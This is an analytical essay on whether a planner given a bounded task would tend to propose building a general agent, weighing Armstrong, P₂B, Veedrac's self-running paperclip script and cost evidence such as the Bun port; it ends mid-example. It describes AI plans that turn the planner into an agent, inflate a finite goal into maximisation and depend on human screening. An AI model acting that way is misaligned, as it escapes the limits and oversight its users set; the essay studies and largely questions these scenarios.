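# Objections to the claim that the best plan for a limited task is to build a general agent

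## What the claim says and what each objection denies

One long-standing proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build systems that recommend actions but leave people to carry them out. For example, someone asks how a hospital could cut its waiting times, the system searches possible courses of action and prints the one it rates highest, and a person decides whether to follow it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the best-known description of such a "tool AI". He compares it to Google Maps, which scores the possibilities, displays its conclusions and has no goals of its own, in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

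Several writers on AI risk doubt that this division of labour would last. They argue that a strong enough planner would tend to answer with a plan to build or switch on an autonomous agent that pursues the goal, because such an agent is so effective. Some of them think this holds even when the goal is harmless and limited. Critics reply that an agent costs too much and takes too long, that it may spoil the task, that people would refuse to run it, that real planners settle for a good enough plan, and that a set of specialised systems could do the job without any agent. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because the claim comes in versions of very different strength and partly because "agent" covers everything from a robot vacuum cleaner to an AI that runs a company.

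### Planners, agents and tasks that end

A *planner* searches for or generates plans and outputs them, but need not carry them out. A *general agent* chooses its own actions toward a goal in many kinds of situations, without a person deciding each step. An *agent-building plan* includes a step that creates or starts a general agent and gives it the goal. A *direct plan* reaches the goal without creating a general agent.

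The claim is about general agents, so it does not cover devices like a Roomba or a thermostat. Readers of one early post on the subject disagreed about whether a Roomba is an agent at all. One thought it obviously was not, and another answered that AI textbooks use it as a standard example of one. Both devices are better described as *controllers*, because they react to what they sense by fixed rules within one narrow job. If the best plan for keeping an office at 20 degrees includes a thermostat, that is no evidence for the claim.

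Language models make it harder to say which systems are agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes "language agents", in which a person supplies an objective, a language model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it in response to feedback. Anthropic's definition of an agent, one of several collected in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), depends on whether the model directs its own processes and tool use. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a still broader definition, which counts a question-answering system as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, checks partial results, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even if it cannot act on anything outside itself. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues add, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), that even a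 system that only answers questions acts on the world indirectly, through the people who read the answers.

On the loosest of these definitions the claim is trivial, because the planner is already an agent before it proposes anything. The more interesting question is whether the plan takes step-by-step decisions in the world away from people. Still, the loose definitions show how small the difference between planning and acting can be, since a few lines of code may turn a language model that writes plans into one that executes them. That will matter in the discussion of cost.

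A *bounded task* has a limited scope, a budget or deadline, and a point at which it is finished. Ordering 10,000 paperclips for delivery tomorrow is a bounded task, unlike getting as many paperclips as possible. The two kinds of task are easier to confuse than they seem. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink without filling everything it could ever reach with pink cars.

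### The claim in its authors' own versions

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the briefest version of the argument in *Tools want to become agents*. He imagines a tool AI that has to find the best realistic plan for some goal, within the money, energy and social power of whoever controls it. The best plans will use those resources most economically. The controllers also have a very unusual resource, the AI itself, which is smart and might be able to improve itself. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. The plan could also take a less obvious form, such as a complicated scheme that converts the AI as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the AI so often and follow its advice so regularly that it ends up acting through them.

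Armstrong's argument gets much of its force from the fact that the AI already exists, so nobody in his scenario has to invent an agent from scratch. He does not compare the agent-building plan with a particular direct plan for a particular goal and show that it is better. He was more cautious in the comments than in the post. He said he could certainly construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan is to become the agent, but that working out how far such cases generalise to the real world was a much longer project.

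Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo start from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that certain steps, such as gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. Someone who wants a cure for a disease and someone who wants a large stamp collection can both use money, and both do better if they stay alive. In *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), they try to reduce all such steps to one maxim: bring about more or better planning toward your goal. Self-preservation keeps a planner around, resources give it better options, and recruiting delegates or building successors adds planners with the same goal. They hold that most good plans involve some step of this sort.

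That is a good deal weaker than saying that most good plans build agents, though the two sound similar. Kumar and Kokotajlo define planning so broadly that it includes carrying the plan out, and they concede that this makes their thesis nearly true by definition. In a footnote, they count glancing up from a phone while walking as an instance, because the glance improves the walker's next decision. A plan can therefore satisfy the maxim without including a general agent. They also say that whenever an obvious action leads directly to the goal, a planner should take it instead of improving its planning further. This exception may well cover most bounded tasks.

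The version that comes closest to current technology is a story. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, published in 2022 by a writer under the name Veedrac, a user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model names two websites that sell them. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short shell script, a text file of commands for a computer to run. The script works as follows:

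1. It asks the same language model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. It takes each idea in turn and asks the model for code that would carry it out.
3. It runs whatever code comes back.

Veedrac counts the script as an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine that optimises for it. The model itself has no wants and no memory from one call to the next. Veedrac says it produced the script because training had made it good at finding things that work, and a loop around a capable model is easy to find and might work. The user reads the script, does not run it, and goes back to the websites. The rest of the story imagines what might have happened if the user had run it: a crash, a mass of unwanted orders, or a growing tree of programs that rewrite and coordinate themselves.

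Two details of the story count against its moral, at least for bounded tasks. First, the direct plan came first, and the script appeared only when the user pressed for something better. Second, the script changed the task. The user had asked for "lots" of paperclips, but the script instructs every later call of the model to get "the most". The handover from planner to agent therefore replaced a request that a finite delivery would have satisfied with one that no delivery could satisfy. Whether real systems make this substitution is an empirical question. If they do, that is a reason to worry about the agent, and also a reason for a careful planner to rate the plan lower.

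The last version concerns very hard goals. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible written plans, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some "superhumanly ambitious" technological goal. His example is fast-running whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. He argues that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone. Success at anything so hard usually takes capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, he says, and plans that involve seizing resources and removing threats are more likely to succeed.

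Bensinger locates the danger in the sequence of actions, whoever or whatever carries it out. He does not say that these plans build agents, or discuss limited goals. The writer Raemon attributes a version in which most plans do involve agents to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in a paraphrased dialogue called *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. In the dialogue, Wentworth says that if you ranked all the possible plans for curing cancer by how likely they are to work, most of those near the top would use "consequentialist" optimisers, meaning processes that pick actions by their predicted results. Such processes are effective and take little information to specify.

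That last remark may explain why the argument looks so much better for hard goals. If a direct plan for curing cancer would fill a library, then a short plan to build something that can work out the rest has a large advantage under any weighting that favours short plans. The direct plan for paperclips fits on one line, so delegation saves nothing. The most popular reply to the dialogue makes a similar point by keeping the argument's wording and changing the goal to beating a grandmaster at chess, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, or taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, yet the commenter is willing to grant it for the galaxy. Whether it holds must therefore depend on some feature of the task, and neither the dialogue nor the long thread beneath it settles which one. One participant suggested difficulty combined with how entangled the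 task is with the real world, which seems a sensible guess but comes with no threshold.

### Some plan, the best plan, most plans

There are three different things that one might be asserting here.

- **Some** successful plan builds a general agent.
- **The best** plan builds a general agent.
- **Most** successful plans build a general agent.

Veedrac's story directly supports only the claim that *some* plan builds an agent, although the commentary around it describes a self-improving agent as a really good answer to the paperclip question. Armstrong says that *the best* plan builds an agent, for "almost any goal" in the body of his post and for "many goals" in its last paragraph. According to Raemon, Wentworth says that *most* plans for hard goals do. Kumar and Kokotajlo also say "most", but about steps that improve planning in general, and Bensinger says "the vast majority", but about danger.

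The claim that most workable plans build an agent does not imply that the best plan does, nor does the second claim imply the first. Suppose a task has 1,000 workable plans, 900 of them build an agent, and the highest-scoring plan is direct. A *maximiser*, a planner that always takes the plan with the highest score, returns the direct plan, while a planner that draws a workable plan at random returns an agent-building plan nine times in ten. If instead only one of the 1,000 plans builds an agent and it scores highest, the maximiser always picks it and the random planner almost never does. Which claim is worth arguing about therefore depends on how the planner selects. Even the modest claim about *some* plan matters when a user keeps rejecting answers and asking for better ones, as Veedrac's user began to do.

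The instrumental convergence thesis may establish that a step is useful, but not that a planner will choose it. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Nick Bostrom's standard statement of the thesis conflates the claim that certain things would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals with the claim that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad gives himself as a counterexample, since money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. A planner scored on cost and approval as well as success is in a similar position. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and proves a version of it for power, but he also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals.

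The formal results are weaker for bounded tasks than their reputation suggests. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that picks, from all the strategies its resources allow, the one with the most valuable final state. Extra resources can only widen its choice, so they never hurt. The first lemma concerns a "cheap lunch", a way of gathering resources that uses up none permanently and draws only on what the main strategy leaves idle. If the agent does not care about the place where it gathers them, adding the cheap lunch makes a strategy do as well as it did before, but no better. For the extra resources to have positive value, the best strategy has to include an action that needs them, and for an order of paperclips it probably doesn't. Building an agent on a fixed budget may not be a cheap lunch at all, since it can compete with the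 task for the same money. The model also doesn't count the money spent or time used along the way, because it assigns value only to the final state.

### "Do X and stop"

In an exchange about bounded tasks under Armstrong's post, a commenter argued that tools are passive by default. A tool AI told to do some finite thing and stop would not create an agent with that goal, because doing so would disobey the "and stop". Armstrong replied that an instruction to stop the current algorithm does not limit the later effects of the hardware and software. A tool ordered to suggest a plan and stop could suggest a plan that turns it into an agent, and then stop. The commenter had meant that if the order is to make a million paperclips and stop, an agent that never stops is the wrong answer. Armstrong granted that an AI with reliably reduced impact would have a reduced impact, but said that this was not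 much help because nobody had solved the problem of building one. The commenter saw no problem to solve, since Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells.

Armstrong and the commenter meant different things by "stop". Armstrong meant that the planner stops acting, and he is right that this leaves open what the plan contains. The commenter meant that stopping is part of the task, which rules out plans whose agent carries on after the millionth paperclip but allows an agent that makes a million and then shuts itself down. Neither side has shown that a plan to build such an agent would beat a direct one.

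The Google Maps example also proves less than the commenter wanted. The claim concerns planners that can output arbitrary instructions or code, but Google Maps can only output routes, so it can never propose an agent. Another participant in the thread made roughly this point, saying that Google has narrowed the search space by hand and that narrowing it safely is the hard part.

### A score for comparing plans

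None of these authors offers a formula for comparing an agent-building plan with a direct one. A crude one is enough to show where they disagree:

**plan score = a × s × B − k × C**

Here *a* is the chance that people approve the plan, *s* the chance that it works if carried out, *B* the value of success, *C* the cost, and *k* the weight the planner gives to cost. The formula includes the full cost even for plans that people reject. This slightly overstates the cost of unpopular plans, but it keeps the terms separate.

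Suppose that filling the order for 10,000 paperclips by tomorrow is worth 100 points. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Buying the paperclips online works with probability 0.95, and building an agent that tries several suppliers and follows up with the courier works with probability 0.98. If approval is certain and cost is ignored, the agent-building plan wins by 98 to 95, and Armstrong's conclusion follows. If cost counts, with *k* = 1, and the purchase costs 2 points and the agent 10, the direct plan wins by 93 to 88. With the same costs, if people would approve the purchase 99% of the time and the agent 60% of the time, the direct plan scores about 92 and the agent-building plan about 49.

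More useful than the particular numbers is the ceiling on what an agent can add. The agent-building plan wins only if

**(a × s for the agent − a × s for the direct plan) × B > k × (extra cost of the agent).**

No plan can do better than certain approval and certain success, so the left side can never exceed *B* times the direct plan's chance of failing. In the example, the direct plan is approved and works 94% of the time, so even the most capable agent can gain only about 6 points, and it loses if its extra costs are higher than that. If the direct plan reached the goal only one time in a hundred, an agent could gain up to about 99 points. This is the main reason why arguments about superhumanly ambitious goals do not carry over to limited ones. However, the limit is no reassurance when success is worth vastly more than any cost the planner could incur. If *B* were a million points and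 costs stayed the same, the same 6% would be worth about 60,000 points, and a maximiser would choose a slightly more reliable plan almost regardless of what it involved.

Each objection concerns a different part of this comparison. The objection about cost and delay concerns *C*, and also *s* if there is a deadline, since a plan that finishes late has failed. One reader of *P₂B* raised a form of this objection, doubting that more separate planners would be the best use of the hardware. The objection that the agent may endanger the task concerns *s* alone. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that agents are harder than tools for both people and other AIs to predict, so an AI would prefer to make more tools. The reply was that the AI could design an agent obedient to one particular goal.

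Human screening works through *a*. In Veedrac's example, the user reads the script and does not run it, so *a* is zero. The effect of a low *a* depends on whether the planner takes it into account. If it does, the planner will not propose the script, or will propose something people are more likely to accept. If it ranks plans on the assumption that somebody will run them, it will keep proposing the script, and preventing the script from being run will depend entirely on the reader.

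The objection from satisficing keeps every term the same but changes the rule for choosing a plan. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose score passes a set threshold. With the threshold at 40, both paperclip plans pass, so the choice depends on the order in which the search reaches them. Some writers think a satisficer could readily produce a maximising agent, so changing the rule may help less than it seems to.

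The appeal to specialised services adds a third plan to the comparison, in which several systems each do one kind of work on request and within set limits. Eric Drexler developed this idea into a general model of advanced AI. The objection succeeds if this plan scores higher than the agent, even if the agent has no flaws.

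## Counting the money and time an agent takes

Before an agent can order a single box of paperclips, somebody has to write it, test it, give it an account and a payment card, and watch it while it runs. A person with a web browser can skip all of that. This is the simplest form of the cost objection, and it looks very strong for a task that needs doing only once, because the whole upfront cost of building the agent goes toward a single order. Most of an agent's value comes from abilities that such a task doesn't use, such as handling the next thousand orders or a completely different job.

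### The break-even point

Suppose that building the agent costs *F*, that each task then costs *c_a* with the agent, and that each task costs *c_d* without it. For *n* tasks, the agent costs *F* + *n* × *c_a* in total and the direct method costs *n* × *c_d*. The agent is cheaper when *F* + *n* × *c_a* < *n* × *c_d*, which rearranges to

**n > F / (c_d − c_a).**

This only makes sense if the agent's cost per task, *c_a*, is smaller than the direct method's, *c_d*. Otherwise, the agent never recovers the cost of building it, however many tasks there are.

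Suppose a company spends $500 of staff time on each insurance claim of a certain kind. An agent that costs $2,000,000 to build and $20 per claim to run would save $480 a claim, so the company would recover the cost of building it after 4,167 claims. At ten claims a week, that would take about eight years. If the company had only one claim to settle, it would spend just over $2 million on the agent to save $500 of staff time.

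Now suppose the agent is a short script around a language model the company already rents, like the script in Veedrac's story, and writing the script costs $5. The company saves money from the first claim, which costs $25 in total instead of $500. The task and the agent's running cost are the same as before, and only *F* has changed.

The size of the task matters too. Suppose ordering paperclips takes ten minutes of someone's time, worth $5, and the agent would use $1 of computing. Each order saves $4, so a $5 script pays for itself on the second order. If a programmer first spends two hours checking the script, at $100 an hour, *F* rises to $205 and the break-even point moves to the 52nd order. With the same two hours of checking, the script for the insurance claim would still pay for itself on the first claim. For a small task, the cost of checking an agent can therefore make it not worth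 building, even if it costs almost nothing to write.

The value of *n* also depends on who counts the tasks. A company that expects to place thousands of orders would spread *F* over all of them. But a planner that scores plans for a single delivery has *n* = 1, so it would reject an agent that was a good investment for the company. Bounded tasks discourage agent-building partly because they make the planner ignore later tasks.

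### Three things people call "building"

The size of *F* depends mostly on whether building an agent means training a new model, adapting an existing one, or running an existing one in a loop.

Training a new model means collecting data, running many computers for weeks or months, and testing the result. The $2 million in the example would be a low price for a leading model. No ordinary one-off task could repay that, so the cost objection is close to decisive against a plan that includes training. However, few people who make the agent-building claim have training a new model in mind. Armstrong starts from an AI that already exists and looks for better uses of it.

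Adapting a model means training it further on examples of the job, or giving it new tools, instructions and practice runs. *MonoScale* (2026) prices a light version of this, adding one more agent to a system that divides work among several. The system runs about 50 warm-up tasks four times each, which costs about $19.50 per new agent. A single full evaluation costs about $50 more. With both included, *F* is $69.50, which the insurance claim repays at once and the paperclips repay on the 18th order. *MonoScale* treats the $19.50 as a moderate expense because the new agent will do many later tasks, which a planner with only one task to finish cannot assume.

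Putting an existing model in a loop takes a few lines of code that carry out the model's output, return the result to the model, and repeat until the job is finished. The user pays for little besides tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. The model is useful across many kinds of task because of its training, which its developer has already paid for. If someone had to build that generality from scratch for one delivery of paperclips, the cost would be enough to refute the claim that a general agent is the best plan. But because a general model can be rented, a general agent may well be cheaper to set up than a specialised one.

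The rest of *F* doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper, because somebody still has to decide which accounts the agent may use, check that it works, and clean up if it doesn't.

### Planners that leave cost out

The main reply to the objection about money and time is that a planner might not count them at all, which means setting *k* to zero in the plan score.

Suppose a task is worth $10,000 if it succeeds, and people would approve any plan. A direct plan works 99.0% of the time and costs $50, while an agent works 99.5% of the time and costs $1,000. A planner that subtracts costs values the direct plan at $9,900 − $50 = $9,850 and the agent at $9,950 − $1,000 = $8,950, so it chooses the direct plan. A planner that counts only success compares $9,900 with $9,950 and chooses the agent, spending an extra $950 for half a percentage point of reliability that is worth $50.

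The cost-counting planner switches to the agent once the agent's extra cost falls below $50, for a total below $100, which is realistic for a loop around an existing model. A planner would take the $1,000 agent even with *k* above zero, as long as it weighs a dollar of cost at less than about five cents. A planner that counts every dollar in full would also pay for the $1,000 agent if success were worth more than $190,000.

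People can easily leave out cost by accident when they ask for the plan most likely to work, or keep asking for a better way, as Veedrac's user does. Researchers have made a similar omission when comparing agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) credits *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) with showing that a narrow focus on accuracy leads to needlessly complex agents. If developers then train or select planners on benchmarks with that focus, the planners may also ignore cost, though this is a guess about training that Kim and colleagues did not test.

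Still, a planner that ignores cost won't necessarily choose an agent, because there are often simpler ways to raise the chance of success. Suppose that the task is a delivery and that the $50 direct plan is an order from one supplier. Placing the same order with a second supplier brings the cost to $100. If each supplier fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, at least one delivery arrives 99.99% of the time. The doubled order then beats the agent even when cost is ignored. It also beats the single order when cost is counted, by 9,899 points to 9,850. This result depends on the failures being independent, though one snowstorm could stop both deliveries, and many tasks cannot be done twice. Even so, a fair test would compare the agent with the best direct plan rather than the most obvious one, which is the comparison Veedrac's story makes.

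A budget also limits a planner that counts only success. If the person who sets the task allows $500, the planner can't build the $1,000 agent, whatever the value of *k*. But a budget restricts the planner less than counting cost would, because the planner has no reason to leave any of the $500 unspent and would accept a $499 agent for the smallest gain in reliability.

### Agents against fixed pipelines

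For repeated work, the alternative to an agent is often a fixed pipeline. Someone decides the steps and their order in advance, and a language model, if there is one, handles only particular steps. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which is about sorting goods into customs categories, repeats the usual advice from practitioners that a fixed workflow gives less variable results and tighter control of cost when the stages are stable and known in advance.

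Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compiled AI*. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, write a program once. The program had to pass checks on its security, syntax, execution and accuracy, and then ran without the model. They compared it with calling the same model once for every task, and with AutoGen, a framework in which model-driven agents work by talking to each other. The first test contained 400 plain-language requests, and for each one the system had to pick the right software function and fill in its inputs.

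| Method | Tokens to build | Tokens per task | Cost per task at 1 million tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 9,600 | 0 | about $0.0006 |
| One model call | 0 | 552 | about $0.022 |
| AutoGen | 0 | 805 | about $0.032 |

Trooskens and colleagues use the same break-even formula, counted in tokens, and find that the fixed program's total use equals that of the single model call after about 17 tasks. By the same formula, its total falls below AutoGen's on the 12th task. The program handled 96% of the requests correctly. All 16 failures appeared while the model was writing and checking the code, so nobody would have unknowingly used a faulty program.

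In this comparison, the agent needs no building and costs a little more per task, while the fixed program has to be paid for in advance. Critics of the agent-building claim assume the reverse, that the agent is expensive to build and cheap to use. For fewer than a dozen tasks, AutoGen is cheaper than the fixed program, especially for a one-off job. The cost objection therefore depends on a direct method already being available, as it is for paperclips, which shops sell. If the direct plan requires new software, it has its own *F*, which may be larger than the agent's.

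The test favoured fixed programs, since picking a function leaves an agent with almost nothing to decide. The lead authors also work at a company, XY.AI Labs, and the dollar figures assume prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so cheaper models would shrink the savings. The second test was harder, using 5,680 invoices with poor scans and hundreds of different layouts. A program that only matched patterns of text got 20.3% of the key fields right. A fixed sequence of steps that called the model to read each field reached 80.0%, the same as a single model call, and AutoGen reached 77.8%. On the rows that list individual items, the fixed sequence scored 80.4% and AutoGen 78.9%. The gaps between the fixed sequence and AutoGen are small, but the results suggest that it was worth paying for the model's ability to read and not for the agents' freedom to organise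 the work.

Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, reports on a system in daily use at Microsoft Azure Networking, which handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, using between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens per run. If it keeps solving that kind in the same way, the system turns its method into a cheaper workflow:

1. After at least 10 successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them, it becomes a hybrid. The steps are now fixed, and the model only interprets or classifies, for 1,000 to 5,000 tokens a run.
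2. After at least 50 successful hybrid runs, and a review by a person, it becomes ordinary code that uses no tokens at all.

When the system started, agents handled almost every incident. Eight months later, ordinary code handled about 45%, hybrids about 30% and agents about 25%. The agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total bill fell by about 40% or more. The change in the mix is enough to explain the lower cost per incident, since using the middle of each token range, the average incident would go from 30,000 tokens to 8,400, a drop of 72%. Malik notes that this was a single organisation and not a controlled comparison.

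Armstrong expects planning to end in an agent, but Azure started with agents and used them to produce plans that need no agent. The saving depends on repetition, though. At Azure it takes at least 60 successful runs to justify a fixed workflow, and Malik expects a smaller benefit where most incidents are new and happen only once. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a faster method, which records one run by an agent and replays it without the model. The claimed saving is 99% of tokens, but only from the second run onwards. A task that happens only once must be done either by the agent at full price or by a direct method that somebody else has already worked out.

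### More planners on the same hardware

The reader of *P₂B* who doubted that extra planners were the best use of the hardware was pointing to an opportunity cost. Computing time that goes to a new agent is no longer available to the planner that created it, even if the hardware is already paid for. Even if the extra planners coordinated with one another, the reader preferred "more planning substrate", which presumably means more computing power for the planning already under way.

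Kim and colleagues ran something close to a test of this, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task. They matched the computing budgets to keep the comparison fair, so the single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each team member. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair and crafting objects in Minecraft.

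On average the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, a team whose members worked separately lowered it from 57% to 17%. One Minecraft task was to make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. The coordinated team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and make the wall, though only the last job needed its own agent. The financial tasks were easier to divide, because different agents could study a company's filings, the news and its operations at the same time.

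Teams always achieved fewer successes per token than the single agent. Centrally coordinated teams achieved about a third as many, and the most elaborate teams about a fifth. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. That figure is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a law, since the statistical term behind it weakened under their stricter tests. If it is roughly right, extra agents would be of little use on easy bounded tasks, such as getting paperclips delivered, where a single planner nearly always succeeds. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have released better ones since, so single agents should now exceed the threshold on more tasks.

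*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains similar results for test questions in algebra, logic and philosophy. With two mid-sized models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on reasoning questions rose and then dropped sharply as the number of agents grew. Extra agents did less harm on questions that mostly needed knowledge. Small models only got worse with more agents.

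So the reader's comment holds up fairly well as a default. But both studies count agents working together on a task, and the claim about building a general agent requires only one. A planner that only writes text gains a great deal from a single agent that can act on that text, and neither study measures this gain.

### Deadlines

The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose an agent takes 30 hours to build and test, and then does each task in 1 hour, while a person takes 6 hours per task. The agent saves 5 hours per task, so it breaks even after six tasks and saves time overall from the seventh. If someone needs a single task finished within 24 hours, building the agent first will miss the deadline, while a person doing the task directly could meet it.

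A missed deadline lowers *s*, so even a planner that ignores cost will count it against a plan, though it won't count a high price. But the deadline has to be part of the goal. If the user wants the paperclips soon but doesn't say so, a planner that counts only success will treat a plan that takes a month the same as one that takes an hour.

Deadlines can also favour the agent. In 40 hours, one person finishes six of these tasks, while the agent takes 30 hours to build and finishes ten in the remaining 10. If the job consists of ten tasks, only building the agent meets the deadline, unless somebody hires a second person. A tight deadline therefore counts against building an agent for a small job and in favour of it for a large one.

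When building means putting an existing model in a loop, the agent's running time is rarely the difficulty. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a simple formula for one step by an agent:

**time = system delay + reasoning tokens / reasoning speed + output tokens / output speed.**

A hypothetical step with a delay of 2 seconds, 3,000 reasoning tokens at 100 a second, and 500 output tokens at 50 a second lasts 2 + 30 + 10 = 42 seconds. An agent that needs 20 such steps finishes in 14 minutes, well within a deadline of tomorrow. Most of the time goes on writing the loop, testing it and waiting for somebody to approve it.

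The formula treats the system delay as random, and when there is a deadline, the slow cases matter more than the average. The invoice program that Trooskens and colleagues tested usually took 2.7 seconds, but about a tenth of the runs needed retries, which raised the mean to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest run took about three minutes. These delays wouldn't matter to someone waiting for paperclips, but the same pattern in a job that normally takes most of the available time would make it late about one time in ten.

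### Porting Bun

Recent evidence against the cost objection comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its developers wrote it in the programming language Zig, and by 2026 it had grown to more than half a million lines. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory largely by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved the whole program from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

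Porting Bun to Rust was a limited task. It had a fixed scope, needed doing only once, and was finished when the new version passed Bun's existing tests on six kinds of computer system. By the usual cost objection, that made it a poor candidate for agents.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and tried the method on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows. Most used a loop in which one copy of Claude wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At peak, about 64 copies worked at once. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that porting the program by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it well about a year.

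In the break-even formula, *n* is 1 and *F* is small, because the model and the software for running the workflows already existed. The result therefore depends only on whether *c_a* is less than *c_d*. On Sumner's estimate, *c_a* is lower as long as an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year, which is a third of $165,000. This leaves out his own time, and the $165,000 covers only the work done until he merged the new code into the main version. Afterwards the team fixed 19 known errors that the port had introduced and went through 11 rounds of security review. Counting his time and this later work would raise the threshold, but probably not enough to change the result.

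Better reasons for caution are that Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, and that the three engineer-years are his own guess. Some outside evidence supports the claim that the port is in real use, though it doesn't confirm the cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found that it contained a version of Bun newer than the latest full release.

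Sumner also says his team would never have spent a year on the port. The realistic alternative was to leave the program in Zig and keep fixing bugs one at a time. Compared with that plan, $165,000 is a large extra expense, and whether it was worth paying depends on how much the team valued a more stable program and on who paid. In an earlier post, Willison (2026) remarked that people who work at Anthropic don't have to pay for their tokens. For the person who decided to go ahead, *k* was therefore much lower than for an outside developer facing the same bill.

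The port also isn't clearly the work of a general agent. The loops were fixed, as in a pipeline, and Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days. He had the instructions changed a couple of minutes into the main run, when copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's work, and again later, when some copies put empty placeholders in place of code that would not compile. But the model chose how to fix problems within each step, so the port was somewhere between an agent and a pipeline.

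The job was also unusually well suited to this treatment. It split into 1,448 files that many copies could translate in parallel, a structure that also helped teams in the financial tasks of Kim and colleagues. Bun already had a set of tests that made more than a million separate checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Testing is normally one of the larger parts of *F*, but most of that work had been done over the preceding years. A team porting a program without such tests would have to write them first or rely on users to report what the agents had broken.

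## Tasks that need decisions while they are being carried out

Jarred Sumner had to correct the instructions twice during the port of Bun, and a plan written at the start would probably have contained neither correction. Events often differ from what the planner expected, so someone or something has to make decisions after the plan is written. This may be the strongest reason to expect plans to include agents, since it applies even when an agent saves no money.

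### Counting the branches

Suppose each step of a job can turn out in three ways. Ten steps can then unfold in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and twenty steps in about 3.5 billion. A plan that lists every response in advance would need about 1.7 billion entries for the twenty-step job, one for each situation that requires a choice of next step, but a program that chooses each step by sensing the current situation might fit on a page.

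However, this count holds only if every history needs its own response. Suppose a van makes a delivery round of twenty stops, and at each stop it gains five minutes, loses five minutes or does neither. If the driver's choices depend only on which stop comes next and how late the van is, all the histories that lead to the same delay before a given stop can share one entry. There is one possible delay before the first stop, three before the second, and so on up to 39 before the twentieth, which makes 400 entries in total. A single rule, such as "skip the break if more than 15 minutes late", could replace most of them.

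Nobody has to write out the branches in advance, either. A person can ask the planner for the first step, carry it out, report what happened and ask for the next one. Twenty requests are enough, whichever of the 3.5 billion histories occurs. This takes up the person's time, and with enough requests it becomes Armstrong's arrangement, in which the AI acts through people. It also fails if the job needs a decision every second, but it works well for making paperclips, where surprises are probably no more urgent than an email from the supplier.

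### Plans with and without observations

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) defines a plan, in its most general form, as a program that outputs actions and takes in information about their results. A plan in this sense can already do some of what people build agents for. The simplest kind is a fixed sequence of actions that ignores results. A branching plan includes different steps for different results, and a looping plan can also repeat earlier steps.

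Their example is building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat. Littman and colleagues compare three plans:

- The fixed plan is to dig twice and then build once, whatever happens. It succeeds 43.75% of the time.
- The branching plan is to dig until there is a moat, up to three times, and then build once. It succeeds 46.875% of the time and takes slightly fewer actions on average.
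- The looping plan doesn't end until the castle is standing, so it succeeds eventually with probability 1.

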